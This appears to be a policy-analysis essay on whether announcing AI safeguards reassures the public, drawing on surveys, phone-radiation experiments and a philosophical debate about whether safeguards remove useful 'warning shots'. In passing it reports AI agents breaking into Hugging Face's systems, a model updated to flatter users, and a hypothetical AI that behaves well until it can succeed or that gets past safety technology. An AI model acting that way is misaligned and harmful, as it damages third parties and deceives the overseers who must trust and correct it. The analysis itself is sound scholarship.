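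The lawsuit is the best evidence that a company's caution can be turned against it, because the plaintiffs used the leaders' own words. But those words were warnings, not decisions to hold back models, and they were not new. Altman and Amodei had both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk in May 2023. The cancellation may have made such warnings more believable, as may the report about worried staff, which appeared after the nonprofits sued. Claude Mythos Preview led directly to urgent official meetings in April, but there is no such direct link between the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and the demands that followed it.

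The testing incidents explain more of the political demands. Blumenthal, the state lawmakers and the European Commission all cited or asked about them, and Baronchelli pointed to the Hugging Face attack to explain why he saw a real risk to the public. The FTC's inquiry and Blumenthal's letter also came before the September cancellation, so the cancellation cannot have caused either. OpenAI's earlier delay in August could still have influenced the FTC's inquiry, since the exact date the inquiry began is not public.

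Pressure may also have caused some of the restraint. TechSpot noted that OpenAI's pause of 18 August came just over a week after Sanders threatened action against companies that failed to slow down. OpenAI instead cited the attack on Hugging Face and Astra's hacking abilities, and it had already delayed Astra. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons to avoid a scandal but also to keep releasing products.

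The announcements of 30 November are harder to interpret. They came 18 days after the lawsuit and six days after the report about worried staff, but Anthropic could have planned its delay before either. The news from Europe four days later does not show that regulators were unmoved by the pauses, because regulators had been asking questions since October and could hardly have prepared an investigation so quickly. A poll that asked the same people about AI companies before and after 30 November could show whether the public was reassured, provided it also asked whether respondents had heard about the pauses.

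## Experiments and surveys on how safeguards change public attitudes

Too much else happened in autumn 2026 for anyone to say how OpenAI's and Anthropic's restraint alone affected public opinion. Randomised experiments avoid this problem. The most relevant experiment on AI safeguards concerns an imaginary AI, and the safeguards protect the AI rather than people. In a series of experiments on mobile-phone radiation, news of precautions tended to make people slightly more worried. None of the experiments described here used a real AI release or incident.

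### An imaginary AI that might suffer

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. They defined subjective experience as the ability to perceive and feel, for instance to feel pleasure or pain. The adults came from an online panel and matched the US population in sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. The AI researchers had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and only about 6% of those who received the invitation took part.

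Participants imagined that it was 2034, that they worked at a technology company, and that they had come to believe its largest AI model might have subjective experience. One group read nothing more. Another read that the company had no safeguards or norms to make painful experiences less likely for the AI, and a third read that it had them. Everyone then rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

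| What people read | Public: average | Public: share in support | AI researchers: average | AI researchers: share in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards exist | 0.25 | 48% | 0.54 | 56% |
| Nothing about safeguards | 0.04 | 42% | 0.52 | 54% |
| No safeguards exist | −0.70 | 21% | −0.60 | 22% |

People who read that safeguards existed were much more supportive than people who read that there were none, mostly because reading that there were none reduced support. Compared with reading nothing about safeguards, reading that none existed lowered the public's support by 0.74 points, while reading that they existed raised it by only 0.21. Among AI researchers, support fell by 1.12 points and rose by 0.02, respectively. When Dreksler and colleagues analysed both samples together, the effect of reading that safeguards existed was not statistically significant.

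The good news may still have affected the public. Given the group sizes and the spread of answers, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from just below zero to about 0.45 points.

People who read nothing about safeguards may have assumed that a large company would have some, in which case confirming it adds little. Alternatively, the text saying that safeguards existed may have raised a new worry. Both texts about safeguards mentioned that the AI might have painful experiences, and the shortest text did not, so readers of the safeguards version learned of a possible harm in the same sentence as the protection against it. A fourth version that mentioned the pain but not the safeguards would have separated these explanations.

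The experiment also differs from a real release in two ways. Its safeguards protect the AI from pain but would not stop it from insulting a user or helping a hacker, and people may care more about safeguards that protect themselves. The participants also imagined being employees of the company, whereas most people who join a backlash are customers, victims or outsiders.

In the same survey, 85% of the public and 68% of the AI researchers agreed that developers should already be introducing safeguards against the harms of AI with subjective experience. The question did not specify whether these were harms to people or to the AI. Even people who strongly want safeguards can be little reassured by hearing that a company has them.

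### Precautions against mobile-phone radiation

Mobile phones and the masts that connect them give off radio-frequency electromagnetic fields. Scientists have not established any harm to health below the legal exposure limits, though some uncertainty remains, for example about heavy use over many years. Many governments recommend precautions anyway, some partly to calm the public.

Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested whether precautions have that effect. For their first experiment they recruited 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck in Austria. Everyone read about a debate over "electrosmog", a popular word for these fields, and learned that an international commission considered the existing limits adequate. Three of the four main versions added a precaution:

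- The commission nevertheless advised keeping exposure from mobile phones as low as possible.
- Many local communities wanted no base stations near schools, hospitals or day care centres.
- Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter in places where people spend a lot of time.

People who read about a precaution felt more threatened by electrosmog, on a scale from 1 to 7, than people who did not. The difference was statistically significant for the stricter limits and the protected places, and narrowly missed significance for the general advice. The groups had not differed in how they rated six other risks, such as nuclear power and crime, before reading anything, so the precaution groups probably did not just happen to contain more anxious people. The effect was small, since the text people read accounted for only about 5% of the variation in ratings, but it was the opposite of what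 policymakers had hoped for.

In the second experiment, with 84 people, the precaution was a demand by local authorities that residents help decide where base stations go. It did not significantly change how threatened people felt, but it lowered their trust that public health was protected. The evidence is weak because the sample was small and mostly young, with a median age of 23.

In both experiments, half the participants also read that some scientists doubted whether current protection was sufficient. This made no measurable difference, which is surprising because such doubt is the usual reason for taking precautions. Wiedemann and Schütz suggested that one sentence may have been too little to have an effect. People may also learn more about a danger from what the authorities do than from hearing that experts disagree.

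Later studies found weaker effects. *When Precaution Creates Misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in nine countries that varied the kind of precaution, how it was presented, and whether people rated mobile phones or base stations first. The results differed between countries and only partly supported the idea that precautions raise perceived risk. They gave no support to the idea that telling people about precautions reduces their concern.

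Böhmert (2018), in *The Public's Reactions to Precaution*, found twelve studies of precautionary information and combined the results of those that had a suitable control group. On average, information about precautions raised the perceived risk of mobile phones by 0.14 standard deviations and that of base stations by 0.18. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical for such questions, the effect for mobile phones would be about a fifth of a point.

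For electromagnetic fields in general, the average rise was 0.15 standard deviations, but chance could explain it. Only two of the studies measured trust in public health protection. One found that precautions reduced trust, and the other found no effect.

The newest of these studies has the most reassuring results. In *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?*, Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2025) surveyed 727 people in Germany and 721 in Greece in spring 2024, when both countries had 5G mobile networks. Everyone read general information about radiation and health. About half also read six tips for reducing their own exposure, such as keeping calls short and not phoning when reception is poor.

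| Average rating from 1 to 7 | Germany, no tips | Germany, tips | Greece, no tips | Greece, tips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about the radiation | 2.61 | 2.77 | 3.85 | 3.97 |
| Danger of phones if you take no precautions | 3.21 | 3.56 | 4.40 | 4.64 |
| Danger of phones if you take precautions | 2.61 | 2.67 | 3.27 | 3.44 |
| Trust in radiation-protection agencies | 4.57 | 4.73 | 4.04 | 4.23 |

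In the main analysis, only one of these eight differences was statistically significant: Germans who had read the tips thought phones were more dangerous for people who took no precautions. Trust did not fall in either country. It was slightly higher among Greeks who had read the tips, but this difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for how much each person cared about the subject. In both countries, people who had read the tips felt more able to control their own exposure.

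That sense of control may be why the results were milder than in 2005. Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues point out that the earlier texts mostly described measures only authorities could take, which may leave readers feeling there is a danger they can do nothing about. The newer study also avoided the alarming word "electrosmog", and people may have become harder to frighten about mobile phones since then. An experiment could test the first explanation by comparing tips for users with limits set by authorities, keeping the wording otherwise the same.

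### Why a precaution can look like a warning

Most people can't judge for themselves how dangerous a phone mast or an AI model is, so they look for clues in how experts and companies behave. A precaution offers protection, but it also suggests that the people taking it think there may be a danger. Hearing about a precaution can therefore calm or alarm people, depending on whether the protection or the sign of danger matters more to them.

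An invented example shows how this works. A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI model will cause serious harm if nobody restricts it. The reader also believes that companies restrict 80% of dangerous models but only 30% of harmless ones. When the company announces restrictions, the reader should now think it 40% likely that the model is dangerous (0.16 ÷ 0.40). Whether the reader worries more or less than before depends on how well the restrictions seem to work:

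| How much of the danger the reader thinks the restrictions remove | Expected chance of harm before the news | Expected chance of harm after the news |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 20% | 10% |
| Half | 20% | 20% |
| A quarter | 20% | 30% |

Announcing a safeguard halves worry among people who trust it but raises worry by 50% among people who doubt it, and neither reaction is irrational.

The result changes if people have already seen the danger. Suppose the reader is 95% sure that a model is harmful because its victims have been in the news for two weeks. The restrictions then raise that belief only to 98%. If they also remove half the danger, the expected chance of harm falls from 95% to 49%. On this reasoning, safeguards should reassure people more after a visible failure, as with Grok's undressing of real people in images, than before one, as with Claude Mythos Preview. None of the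 experiments tested this, because none compared people who had seen a failure with people who had not.

The German results fit the reasoning well. The tips raised the perceived danger of using a phone without precautions but not with them, so people seem to have taken the tips both as a sign of danger and as protection.

Böhmert tried two ways of rewording precautionary advice about phones so that it would not raise perceived risk. Explaining that the advice was meant to help people who were already concerned made no difference. When the text explained why the measures reduced exposure, readers rated phones as clearly more dangerous for anyone who did not follow the measures. It is plausible, though untested, that an AI company describing in detail how its filters block instructions for biological weapons would likewise draw attention to what the model could do without them.

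An average can also hide opposite reactions. In a 2004 British survey that Böhmert summarises, 40–50% of people said that a given official precaution had increased their concern, and 20–30% said that it had reduced it. The evidence conflicts on who reacts in which way. In British focus groups, people who had paid little attention to the risk found the government's precautions somewhat reassuring, while those who were already worried doubted them. But in Böhmert's own experiments, the people who became more concerned were mainly those who were not anxious by nature.

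### What does not carry over to AI

The phone experiments concerned a harm that scientists had not found. Some harms from AI are well documented, including the altered photographs of women and children that Grok posted. People learn less from a precaution against a known harm, so it may worry them less than these experiments suggest.

The messages in the phone studies came from expert commissions, local communities or a radiation-protection agency, none of which sold phones. AI companies usually announce their own safeguards and may profit from seeming responsible or from seeming to have built something powerful. Readers who suspect this may discount both the reassurance and the warning. The studies also measured trust in public protection rather than in a manufacturer, so they can't show how safeguards affect the reputations of OpenAI or Anthropic.

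Unlike advice to keep phone calls short, many AI safeguards change the product itself, and some of the angriest reactions came from people who encountered a safeguard while using it. The campaigners for GPT-4o, for example, had their own sensitive conversations switched to another model. An experiment on news about a safeguard can't predict how people will react when one refuses or redirects them.

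People can also worry without joining a backlash. Böhmert found that precautionary advice did not make people more anxious at the time, or give more of them symptoms when they believed a sham wireless antenna was exposing them to radiation. Böhmert concluded that the rise in perceived risk was too small to have further effects. People may still change what they do, though changing a habit is much easier than joining a campaign. In one study from the same review, 54% of those who read a booklet containing precautions tended to change how they used their phones over the next two weeks, compared with 35% of those whose booklet omitted them.

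Finally, more worry is sometimes warranted. If a model really can break into computer networks, people who run networks should become more concerned when they hear that its developer has restricted it. In the phone studies, a rise in perceived risk counts as a bad outcome because the radiation is probably harmless.

### What people want from AI rules

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on which kinds of regulation people prefer. In December 2025, the researchers surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The researchers randomly varied three features of each proposal: whether it put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge,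 and whether it was national or international. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

Putting safety ahead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, from roughly 44% to 56%. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and small enough in China to be due to chance. Whether governments or companies regulated AI, and whether the rules were international or national, mattered only about a quarter as much. On average people preferred governments and international rules, but Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, and for AI at work there was no clear preference between companies and governments.

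These results agree with the German and American survey by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, in which people valued measures against harmful content. They also suggest that many people care more about whether somebody puts safety first than about who does it. This is somewhat encouraging for companies that regulate themselves, although the politicians and scientists who responded to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra cared a great deal about who was in charge. But the experiment concerned general principles, and people who prefer safety to innovation in a survey may still be angry when a filter blocks a request for help with homework.

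### Audits and labels

An independent check might persuade people who doubt a company's account of its own safeguards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for such checks on the most advanced AI companies. They think transparency alone is not enough, because many details are confidential for good reasons and take an expert to interpret. They also think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies that assess themselves. They want auditors to see private information, such as how a company trains its models and makes safety decisions, and then publish conclusions that others can rely on.

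One proposal for auditing AI companies has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, recommended as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors get more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels. Audits would also need regular updating, since a change to a model can make their conclusions misleading within days or weeks. GPT-4o, for example, was already a familiar product when it changed quickly in April 2025, after an OpenAI update made it flatter users.

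Brundage and colleagues want people to have good reasons for confidence, but an audit might not make the public more confident. One experiment on phones suggests that a label may do little to reassure people. In 2008 researchers told some participants about the Blue Angel, a German label for phones that meet a stricter, precautionary radiation value, and gave others only basic information. According to Böhmert, who reviewed the study, the two groups did not differ in how safe they thought phones with various radiation values were. Participants' earlier level of concern made no difference either.

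Unlike the stricter limits in Innsbruck, the Blue Angel label did not alarm people, but it did not reassure them either. An audit of an AI company might do more to reassure people, because it would address a suspicion that the company is hiding something, whereas the label certified a number that buyers could already look up. The audit might do less if people have never heard of the auditor.

The choice of auditor probably matters too. Dreksler and colleagues asked whose opinion should count in deciding whether an AI has subjective experience. Among the public, 78% rated the views of technical AI experts as very or extremely important, 77% those of AI ethics experts, and only 33% those of policymakers. An audit of safeguards involves different questions, but these results weakly suggest that the public would give more weight to a technical institute's verdict than to a minister's.

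### Trust, perceived risk and support for restrictions

Small changes in perceived risk or trust would matter more if they led people to demand action. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, looked for this link in a representative US survey from 2023. They asked about mild measures, such as slowing AI development, and strong ones, such as banning advanced systems. People who saw more risk in AI or trusted the government more were more likely to support restrictions, while those who trusted AI companies or the technology itself were less likely to.

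Lundgren and Tallberg also found more support for regulation among people who thought AI risky. But in the seven countries they surveyed, trust in technology firms and trust in government had no significant connection with support for regulation. The link with perceived risk is more consistent across the two surveys than the link with trust, though the surveys asked different questions two years apart, and a person can agree that AI "requires regulation" without wanting to ban anything.

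Even if news of a safeguard raises perceived risk, and perceived risk in turn raises support for restrictions, the total effect would be tiny. If the news raises perceived risk by 0.15 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of perceived risk raises support by 0.3 standard deviations, support would rise by 0.045 standard deviations, too little to notice in an ordinary poll. The link between perceived risk and support may also not be causal, since people who dislike AI for other reasons may both call it risky and want it restricted.

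These surveys asked different questions of different samples in different countries, so comparing them can't show whether attitudes are becoming more negative. All of them, like the Pew survey of June 2025, also predate Claude Mythos Preview, the recall of Claude Fable 5 and the break-ins by OpenAI's agents. A poll that repeated the same question through 2026 could show whether opinion changed after each of these events, but it could not separate the effect of a safeguard from the effect of the danger that prompted it.

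### Where the results agree, and a test on a real release

People in many countries want AI developers and regulators to put safety first. In the experiment on the suffering AI, participants reacted strongly to hearing that a company had no safeguards, but hearing that safeguards existed changed support only slightly. In the phone studies, hearing about safeguards tended to leave perceived risk unchanged or a little higher. This pattern suggests that many people think companies ought to have safeguards anyway, and so give them little credit for announcing any. The evidence on trust is too mixed to predict whether an announcement would raise or lower it.

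An experiment on a real release would need to separate news of a danger from news of the protection against it. Researchers could recruit both users and non-users of AI before a launch, then send each person one of four short reports on the day:

| | Says nothing about safeguards | Describes the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Says nothing about dangerous abilities** | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| **Describes the dangerous abilities** | Version 3 | Version 4 |

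All four versions would be accurate and would differ only in what they left out. If version 2 worried people more than version 1, mentioning the safeguards would have alerted them to a danger. If version 4 worried people less than version 3, mentioning the safeguards would have reassured people who already knew of the danger. Both could be true, which would explain much of the confusion in the existing results. Researchers could also tell half the readers that the description of the safeguards came from the company and the other half that it came from an independent auditor, provided that an auditor had really checked the safeguards.

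Experiments should measure actions as well as opinions. Researchers could give participants the chance to sign a real petition, write to a legislator or cancel a subscription, and check again a month later. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on mobile phones, a study needs about 800 people for each version. To have the same chance of detecting a drop from 5% to 4% in the share who sign a petition, it needs about 6,700 for each. Participants would also see other news about the release, which would shrink the differences between the groups, so the first few days would be the most informative.

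A separate experiment would have to test how people react to using a restricted model. A company could not responsibly remove protection against dangerous requests for some users, but it could randomly assign people to a strict or an ordinary filter, if both were safe enough, and compare complaints and cancellations. Counting posts, as Rahimzadeh and colleagues did on Reddit, would not be enough, because the researchers would not know which filter each person had.

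A survey could address a question that the release of Claude Fable 5 left open, which is whether AI developers object more to a limit on help with building advanced AI or to secrecy about it. Researchers could describe such a limit to several hundred developers, telling half that the model would announce it and the other half that it would not. If the second group were much angrier, secrecy would deserve more of the blame than the limit itself.

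## The argument that preventing small failures removes a useful warning

A safeguard that prevents a small failure also prevents any backlash against that failure. Some philosophers argue that this can make the future more dangerous, because safeguards let AI become more powerful before it first fails badly, and because people who never see an accident are less likely to support a ban on the most dangerous research. The claim about a ban is more plausible, but it depends on how often accidents lead to limits that work. Visible AI failures have so far led to much attention and some narrow rules, but nothing that stops companies from building more powerful models.

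### The doomed rock climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks a bystander for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. A fall now may break a few bones, but a fall from higher up could kill her. The philosophers conclude that giving her the chalk would be irresponsible.

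They apply the same reasoning to AI, using four premises:

- AI will at some point fail seriously.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
- We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safeguards than if we don't.
- If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

If all four premises are true, we shouldn't provide safeguards. Only the first premise requires certainty. The climber might land on pillows or spikes, so one high fall could turn out better than one low one, but higher falls still do more damage on average.

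The philosophers define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, although they think other definitions would also work. Tay's insults and Grok's altered photographs are far below that threshold. The philosophers also exempt most everyday precautions from their argument. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make the instruments more dangerous in future.

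The third premise is most convincing for safeguards that also make AI easier to sell, as critics said of RLHF. The philosophers argue that if AI seems safe, it will attract more money, and dangerous systems may arrive sooner. The premise doesn't apply to a halt in development. A reader who shared the paper on the forum LessWrong, in a post with the same title, objected that a pause is the main safety measure people are arguing for. A pause is more like telling the climber to stop where she is. The philosophers themselves mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as a possible consequence of their argument.

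### Does the first failure matter most?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne expect some critics to reject the first premise and argue that safety can improve faster than danger grows. They reply that every safeguard relies on fallible people and equipment, and that the last steps towards perfect reliability are the hardest, whereas causing damage takes no precision. They argue that danger will sometimes outpace safety for a while, even if AI helps to improve safety.

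These are good reasons to doubt that safeguards will ever be perfect, but an imperfect safeguard can still be worth having. A safeguard that makes failures ten times as deadly still saves lives on average if it cuts the chance of failure from 100% to below 10%. The philosophers' reply is stronger if AI's potential for harm has no upper limit, as they think possible, because then no fixed level of reliability is enough.

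Other critics might try to limit the damage instead of preventing the failure. The philosophers doubt that this would help much against the worst disasters, but they make an exception for measures that do both. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would help the climber go up and give her something to grab as she fell. Many AI safeguards also do both. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and can switch the model off, as Microsoft did with Tay.

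A third group of critics would look beyond the first failure. The philosophers imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, when we can save only the village. Saving it would make the first successful attack a larger one, but we should obviously still save it. The philosophers reply that AI disasters are less predictable than the terrorist's attacks, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. They add that if the argument against safeguards works for one climb, it also works for every later climb.

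That last reply overlooks how often failures happen. In a hypothetical example, the damage an AI failure can do grows by one unit a year. Without safeguards, AI fails every year, doing one unit of damage in the first year, two in the second and so on, for a total of 55 after ten years. With safeguards, it fails only in the fifth and tenth years, for a total of 15. The first failure is five times as bad with safeguards, but the total damage is about a quarter as large. Companies usually carry on after a failure, unlike a climber after a fall. Going without safeguards is better in this example only if an early failure makes people stop or slow down.

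### Accidents as a route to a ban

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) explains how an early failure might have that effect. It describes four ways humanity could survive AI, including a worldwide ban on research that would make AI extremely powerful. Such a ban faces three obstacles: many people don't believe the danger is real, companies and governments want the benefits, and each competitor expects its rivals to carry on if it stops. An accident could convince people of the danger. It could also help governments agree by drawing their attention to the same AI ability as the obvious one to ban.

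The philosophers illustrate a drawback of preventing accidents with an imaginary case they call the Crucial Scenario. In 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody acts to stop further development. In 2040 a more powerful system gets past the old technology and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that we should let every accident happen, since preventing one avoids its direct harm and may hardly affect the chance of a ban.

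They expect larger accidents to be more persuasive but less likely. An accident is also more likely to lead to a ban if AI clearly caused it and nobody can blame human error or an easily fixed fault. They write that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships and that nuclear accidents made reactors harder to build. But governments have not banned cars, which kill more than a million people a year, or most sources of air pollution, which kills about seven million.

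The philosophers recommend more work on "accident leveraging", which means preparing to use an accident or near-accident to bring about a ban. They suggest that people who favour this approach may have reason to prefer laws that make companies pay for accidents over laws that require a licence before release, because licences are more likely to prevent accidents.

### What the warning claim depends on

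A simple calculation with invented figures shows when the loss of a warning would outweigh the protection a safeguard provides. Let *c* be the chance of a catastrophe if nobody heeds a warning, *q* the chance of an early, smaller failure, and *r* the chance that such a failure leads to effective restraint. The chance that a warning prevents the catastrophe is *qr*, so the remaining risk is *c*(1 − *qr*).

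| Invented example | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if no warning is heeded (*c*) | 10% | 9% |
| Chance of an early failure (*q*) | 50% | 10% |
| Remaining risk if *r* is 40% | 8.0% | 8.6% |
| Remaining risk if *r* is 10% | 9.5% | 8.9% |

Safeguards raise the overall risk when *r* is 40%, because they remove so many useful warnings, but lower it when *r* is 10%. The overall risk is the same with or without safeguards when *r* is about 24%.

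The answer also depends on how well the safeguards work against the catastrophe itself. If they cut *c* to 7% instead of 9%, going without them would be safer only if *r* were above about 70%. If they cut it to 5%, safeguards would be better even if every early failure led to restraint. In the Crucial Scenario, the technology from 2030 is useless in 2040, so the safeguard doesn't reduce *c* at all, and any chance of a successful warning counts against it. People who expect lessons from today's safeguards to help with later systems should find the scenario much less persuasive.

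The calculation also assumes that restraint removes the danger completely. If it removed only half, as a temporary pause might, the two risks would be equal at an *r* of about 49%.

### Reasons to think that few failures lead to restraint

People can recognise a warning only if they already know something about the danger. Someone who has never heard how AI might escape human control may see only a faulty product or a careless employee. And because a warning shot stops short of disaster, people may also conclude that existing protections are good enough. Bing Chat's hostile messages alarmed some people in 2023, but Microsoft shortened the chatbot's conversations and companies kept racing to build better chatbots.

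*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argues that people must prepare now to make use of a warning. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers could work out exactly what had gone wrong because they were already close to a working rocket. Developers understand much less about why an AI model behaves as it does, so an accident may teach them less.

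The journal *Philosophy of AI* published *AI Survival Stories* and four replies to it, two of which discuss accidents. Sterri and Skjelbred argue in *Automation and Its Discontents* that companies could present a malfunction that killed a few people as a technical glitch, while a much larger accident might come too late. They worry most that there may be no serious warning at all, because a dangerous AI system might behave well until it is powerful enough to succeed.

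In the other reply, Vredenburgh points out that some dangers build up gradually. Before the financial crisis, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from others, so its troubles did not lead to stricter rules. If society comes to depend on many connected AI systems, it could become fragile in the same way, without an early accident to reveal the problem. Vredenburgh recommends testing how whole systems cope with shocks, as central banks now do.

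Even a warning that everyone understands may not stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models competitors who would all suffer from a disaster, whoever caused it. A warning makes the disaster look worse by the same amount for the leader and the followers, so no competitor gains a new reason to let a rival win. If each believes it is more careful than its rivals, the warning may even speed up the race. In this model, a warning works only if it leads to rules that change what competitors gain or lose, for example by making them pay for the damage they cause.

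### What happened after the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face was a real-world test of these ideas. AI had clearly caused the incident, the victim was outside the company, and the damage was limited. Two days later, House members unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The Department of Homeland Security would hold that power (Sweezy, 2026, *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*).

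In September, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). One of them, Republican Josh Hawley, called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless". *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that Hawley supported his inquiry by citing recent warnings that AI threatens human existence. This fits the view that earlier warnings help people see an incident as important.

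On 29 September a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California. It asked for a court order, rather than money, to stop the company and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". At a Senate hearing the next day, Hawley argued that developers should be liable for damage, saying "if you break it, you pay for it." But *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead.

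The attack therefore weakened one obstacle to a ban by making politicians take the danger more seriously, but it did not overcome the fear of falling behind. No major bill on advanced AI had become law by early December, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks after pausing some model work.

Grok's undressing of women and children in photographs had a clearer legal result. An EU ban on AI systems for making such images took effect within a year. The harm was easy to see, the victims could speak for themselves, and legislators could ban one use without giving up the benefits of AI. For the same reasons, the ban does little to limit more powerful models. The case suggests that *r* may be fairly high for narrow rules against a specific harm, but the argument about catastrophe depends on the value of *r* for much broader limits.

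There are too few cases to estimate that broader figure. Even if *r* were 24%, the chance that none of three independent failures led to effective restraint would be about 44% (0.76³). The attack on Hugging Face also happened less than five months ago, and laws can take years to pass.

### Job losses as another kind of warning

Sterri and Skjelbred think mass unemployment would be more likely than accidents to lead to a ban, because companies could not easily dismiss it as a glitch and trade unions could organise workers in many countries. Slow job losses might never unite workers, so Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that people who want a ban might support faster automation in the short run.

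Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered in December 2025 that labour unrest has usually delayed automation rather than stopped it for good. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery in nineteenth-century England. One exception is a New Jersey law, inspired partly by worries about automation, that still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Unrest in one country also does little to change policy in another, and AI becomes harder to remove as more businesses depend on it.

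### The moral objection to hoping for harm

Vredenburgh imagines a regulator who doesn't insist on strong safety measures because they believe only an accident will create enough support for a ban. The regulator intends the victims' suffering to benefit everyone else, which on some moral views treats the victims merely as a means. A regulator who loosened the rules only to help the economy would not be using anyone this way, but would have no plan for getting an accident of the right size. Vredenburgh concludes that if decision-makers refuse to use people this way, humanity's survival depends largely on luck.

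Sterri and Skjelbred also doubt that it is acceptable to greatly increase the chance of serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. They add that people who did nothing to prevent an accident will not be credible when they use it to argue for safety.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in the sense that matters morally. They want people to be ready to act when an accident happens. This is a good defence of a campaigner who drafts a law in advance, but a weaker one of regulators and developers, whose job is to prevent accidents. It also fits poorly with the philosophers' own suggestion that there may be reason to prefer laws that prevent fewer accidents.

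A count of expected deaths does not overcome the objection, because the result depends on *r*, and nobody knows whether *r* is closer to 40% or 10%. In the invented example with *r* at 40%, going without safeguards lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.6 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, that saves about 50 million lives on average, while the extra early failures, at 10,000 deaths each, kill about 4,000 people. With *r* at 10%, going without safeguards instead causes nearly 50 million more deaths on average. Anyone who withheld a safeguard to reduce expected deaths would therefore be accepting more deaths now without knowing whether the risk of catastrophe would fall or rise.

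### Warnings without victims

People can sometimes learn from a danger before it hurts anyone. The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview led American officials and bank chiefs to meet urgently the same day, although the evidence of danger came from tests. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes among its open research questions how to set up controlled scenarios that serve as convincing warnings and how warnings lead to useful change.

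Developers could also publish the failures that their safeguards stop. Suppose this raised the chance of a public warning in the invented example back to 50%, but a near miss was only half as persuasive as a real failure, so *r* fell from 40% to 20%. The remaining risk with safeguards would be 8.1%, almost the same as the 8.0% without them, and small failures would hurt far fewer people. In the Crucial Scenario, the city's narrow escape would then be public knowledge in 2030.
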